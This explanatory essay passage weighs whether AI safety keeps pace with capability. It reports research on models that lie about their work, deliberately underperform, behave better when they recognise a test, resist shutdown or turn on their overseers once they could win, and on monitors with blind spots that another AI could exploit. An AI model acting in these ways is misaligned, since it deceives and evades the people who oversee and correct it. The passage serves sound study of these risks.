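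Goertzel was building on an argument by Richard Loosemore, who asks how an AI could understand thousands of ordinary requests and then interpret "maximize human happiness" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that an AI willing to follow plans it knew contradicted its instructions would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block. This is a good reason to expect the AI to understand its instructions. But trainers can correct the sonnet mistake because they can see it, and they have no such chance to correct the AI's response to an option it has never had, so the AI with the electrodes could also handle every ordinary request correctly.

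The Value Learning Thesis covers AI only up to human level. For superhuman AI, Goertzel proposes a Value Evolution Thesis, which also appears in the journal version of his argument, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. He suggests that an AI that starts with human values and improves itself carefully will end up with roughly the range of minds that people would reach by carefully upgrading their own brains. He expects both the AI and the upgraded people to have values radically different from today's. This doesn't worry him, but the thesis leaves open whether a superhuman AI will treat present-day people well.

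### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. After the training, covert actions were about thirty times rarer. However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from greater evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

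Other work from around the same time supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal signal distinguishing tests from ordinary use grew steadily stronger with model size.

If the ability to recognise tests grows with capability, it can create a safety trend by itself. Suppose that every model in a series misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks a situation is real and 0.1 per cent when it thinks it is in a test. A model that recognises half of its tests will misbehave in about 5 per cent of them, one that recognises 90 per cent in 1.1 per cent, and one that recognises 99 per cent in 0.2 per cent. Measured misbehaviour falls 25-fold while behaviour in real use stays the same.

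Recognising a test doesn't show bad intentions, since an honest student can also recognise an exam. Developers can also use a model's uncertainty about whether an opportunity is real by staging convincing opportunities to misbehave. In the example of the AI that might seize control, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that the opportunity is real, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds 60 per cent. If the AI thinks that at least 40 per cent of such opportunities are staged, it will never try, however powerful it is. But this works only while people can build tests that the AI can't distinguish from real life, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than its testers.

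### Superhuman Go programs

Researchers can already study a superhuman system in Go, where KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat KataGo. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

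The attacker was generally so weak at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading Go programs.

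In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had trained the program on positions that resembled the attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, winning between about 78 and 91 per cent of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

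A Go rating measures average performance over the observed range, against ordinary opponents who rarely play the way an attacker does. An attacker looks for positions outside that range. The results show that a program can become far stronger than humans and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. They also show that someone who tested the repaired program only against the old attack would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

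Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules are exact, the board is small, and programs train against opponents who are trying to beat them. An AI that gives medical advice or controls a power grid has none of those advantages. But the attackers had access to KataGo's neural network and could play it a huge number of times. Few people could withstand an opponent who could practise endlessly against a copy of their brain. Copies do matter for AI, though, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

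KataGo lost because of a gap in its competence, not because of its goals, so these experiments aren't evidence that an AI would betray anyone. They are more relevant to plans to have one AI monitor another. A monitor might detect misconduct better than any person on average and still have a blind spot that the other AI could search for. A similar blind spot in a superhuman AI might help people stop it, if they found it in time.

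### Whether abilities or aims carry over further

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers tried to give it. He expects AI at some point to become good at fields far outside its training, such as biotechnology, and to stop behaving well at about the same time. He calls this a sharp left turn, which, unlike a treacherous turn, doesn't require the AI to have been hiding anything.

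His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants as such. Those drives worked well in their original environment. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Soares thinks many kinds of training push an AI towards the same methods of accurate and useful thinking, because those methods work everywhere, but that nothing comparable pushes it towards its developers' goals. An AI with false beliefs about physics makes plans that fail, whereas one with a slightly wrong goal can still do everything its trainers ask. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training tends to favour simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new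 cases more than it helps aligned behaviour. Soares also thinks almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, so a more capable AI has more reason to override its training to accept shutdown.

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. He points out that a reward model is often a small addition to a much larger model that supplies the abilities. Byrnes illustrates the idea by saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

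*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a study of mathematical reasoning, provides some support for Millidge. It found that evaluators trained on easier problems, at levels 1 to 3 of a standard collection, could effectively score candidate solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. But mathematics has right answers, so Soares would also expect this kind of judgement to carry over. The small size of reward models is weaker support than it seems, because they build on everything the larger model has learned. An accurate judge can also be a poor target, as in the earlier example of the regulator whose strictest standard selected faulty tests.

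Much of the disagreement is about motivation. Millidge's argument makes it plausible that a superhuman AI would know what people want. Soares agrees that models will do well on moral questions, but says this is little evidence either way, because knowing what people want doesn't make an AI act on it.

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how independently the AI works. He replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago with drives that suit life in Africa at the time, including a taste for sugar so they will eat fruit and curiosity so they will explore. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. Humans have transformed their surroundings by inventing things, and the drives she gave them now produce behaviour she never saw in her tests. An AI that keeps making discoveries could also transform its surroundings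 and begin to behave in new ways, so Byrnes doesn't think testing before release can provide high confidence.

One could answer that Ev did fairly well, since humans are numerous and still have children. Whether she should be pleased depends on what she originally wanted, and Byrnes points out that the storyteller decides that. His stronger point is that she would be surprised. But Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can check on theirs every day.

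Another gap in Soares's argument is that, even if scientific reasoning and the determined pursuit of goals have the same logical structure, an AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursued any goal determinedly enough to resist its developers. The developers might then be able to use that AI to solve the remaining problems. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he hasn't specified the thresholds.

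### Small steps and weak supervisors

Developers could make each system slightly more capable than the last, test it, and use it to help supervise the next, instead of projecting a trend all the way to superhuman AI. Joe Carlsmith has developed a similar plan, described in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, in which developers would control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their labour.

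Small steps help even against a strategic AI, but they are still a terrible gamble. In the earlier example, a developer who jumps from level 5 to level 7 gets a system with a 99 per cent chance of seizing control, so only 1 per cent of first attempts fail and reveal the danger. A developer who moves up in tiny steps first meets an attempt when the chance is barely above 60 per cent, so nearly 40 per cent of first attempts fail.

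Whether many small steps are safer than a large one depends on how quickly the risk per step falls as steps get smaller. Suppose a single jump has a 40 per cent chance of producing a system that its supervisors fail to control. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, ten steps at 4 per cent each have a combined risk of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent, only slightly lower than that of the single jump. If the risk is proportional to the square of the size, each step has a risk of 0.4 per cent, and the combined risk is 3.9 per cent.

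Experiments on weaker systems supervising stronger ones provide some evidence about such steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included. They measured the performance gap recovered,

(student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 84, it has recovered 24/30, or 80 per cent, of the gap. With their best method, GPT-4 recovered nearly that much on language tasks under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to teaching a model good behaviour, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

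The strong models in these experiments had no incentive to resist their supervisors, so the results show whether a strong model can learn what a weak supervisor meant, but not whether it will act on what it learned. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human writing about tasks like those in the test, whereas a superhuman system might have to generalise to questions that no human has answered.

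In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other. They then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would work, with each trusted system overseeing a slightly stronger one. They rated general capability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to win about ten games in eleven. For a 400-point gap, with the best number of steps, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent at finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The estimated success rates fell as the gap widened.

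These games are artificial, and real supervisors could use inspections, passwords and the power to switch a system off. But the games are still relevant to the premise that safety work will keep pace with AI capabilities. A developer could multiply its spending on supervision and still fall behind if each step beyond human level made supervision less effective.

### What each view predicts

| View | Up to human level | Beyond human level | Evidence that would count against it |
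|---|---|---|---|
| Simple projection | Safety rises with capability | Safety keeps rising | A more capable model that behaves worse despite equal safety training |
| Bostrom | Safety may rise steadily | An AI with bad goals turns on people when it expects to win | AIs that could clearly win but keep cooperating |
| Goertzel | Well-taught AIs acquire human values | Their values change much as upgraded humans' would | AIs with little spare computing power that fake values convincingly |
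| Soares | Alignment scores improve | Abilities carry over to new fields and good behaviour doesn't | Broad mastery of new fields without a loss of alignment |
| Millidge | Models learn to judge outcomes easily | Their judgement still guides them in new situations | Judgement that fails sooner than ability does |
| Small steps | Tests reveal faults that developers can fix | Each system can supervise a slightly stronger one | Supervision that fails even across small gaps |

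Safety scores that rise up to human level are consistent with every view in the table, so they can't show which is right. The early appearance of deception is more informative. The most patient AI Bostrom describes would show no sign of bad intentions until it could win, but o3 took covert actions in 2025, when it had no prospect of overpowering anyone. This counts against the idea that a turn must come without any warning, and it fits Goertzel's expectation that AIs that are bad at faking good intentions will reveal themselves. However, developers train their models against the deception they catch. When covert actions become thirty times rarer, the model may have become more honest or better at recognising tests, and a low score on the same tests can't distinguish between the two.
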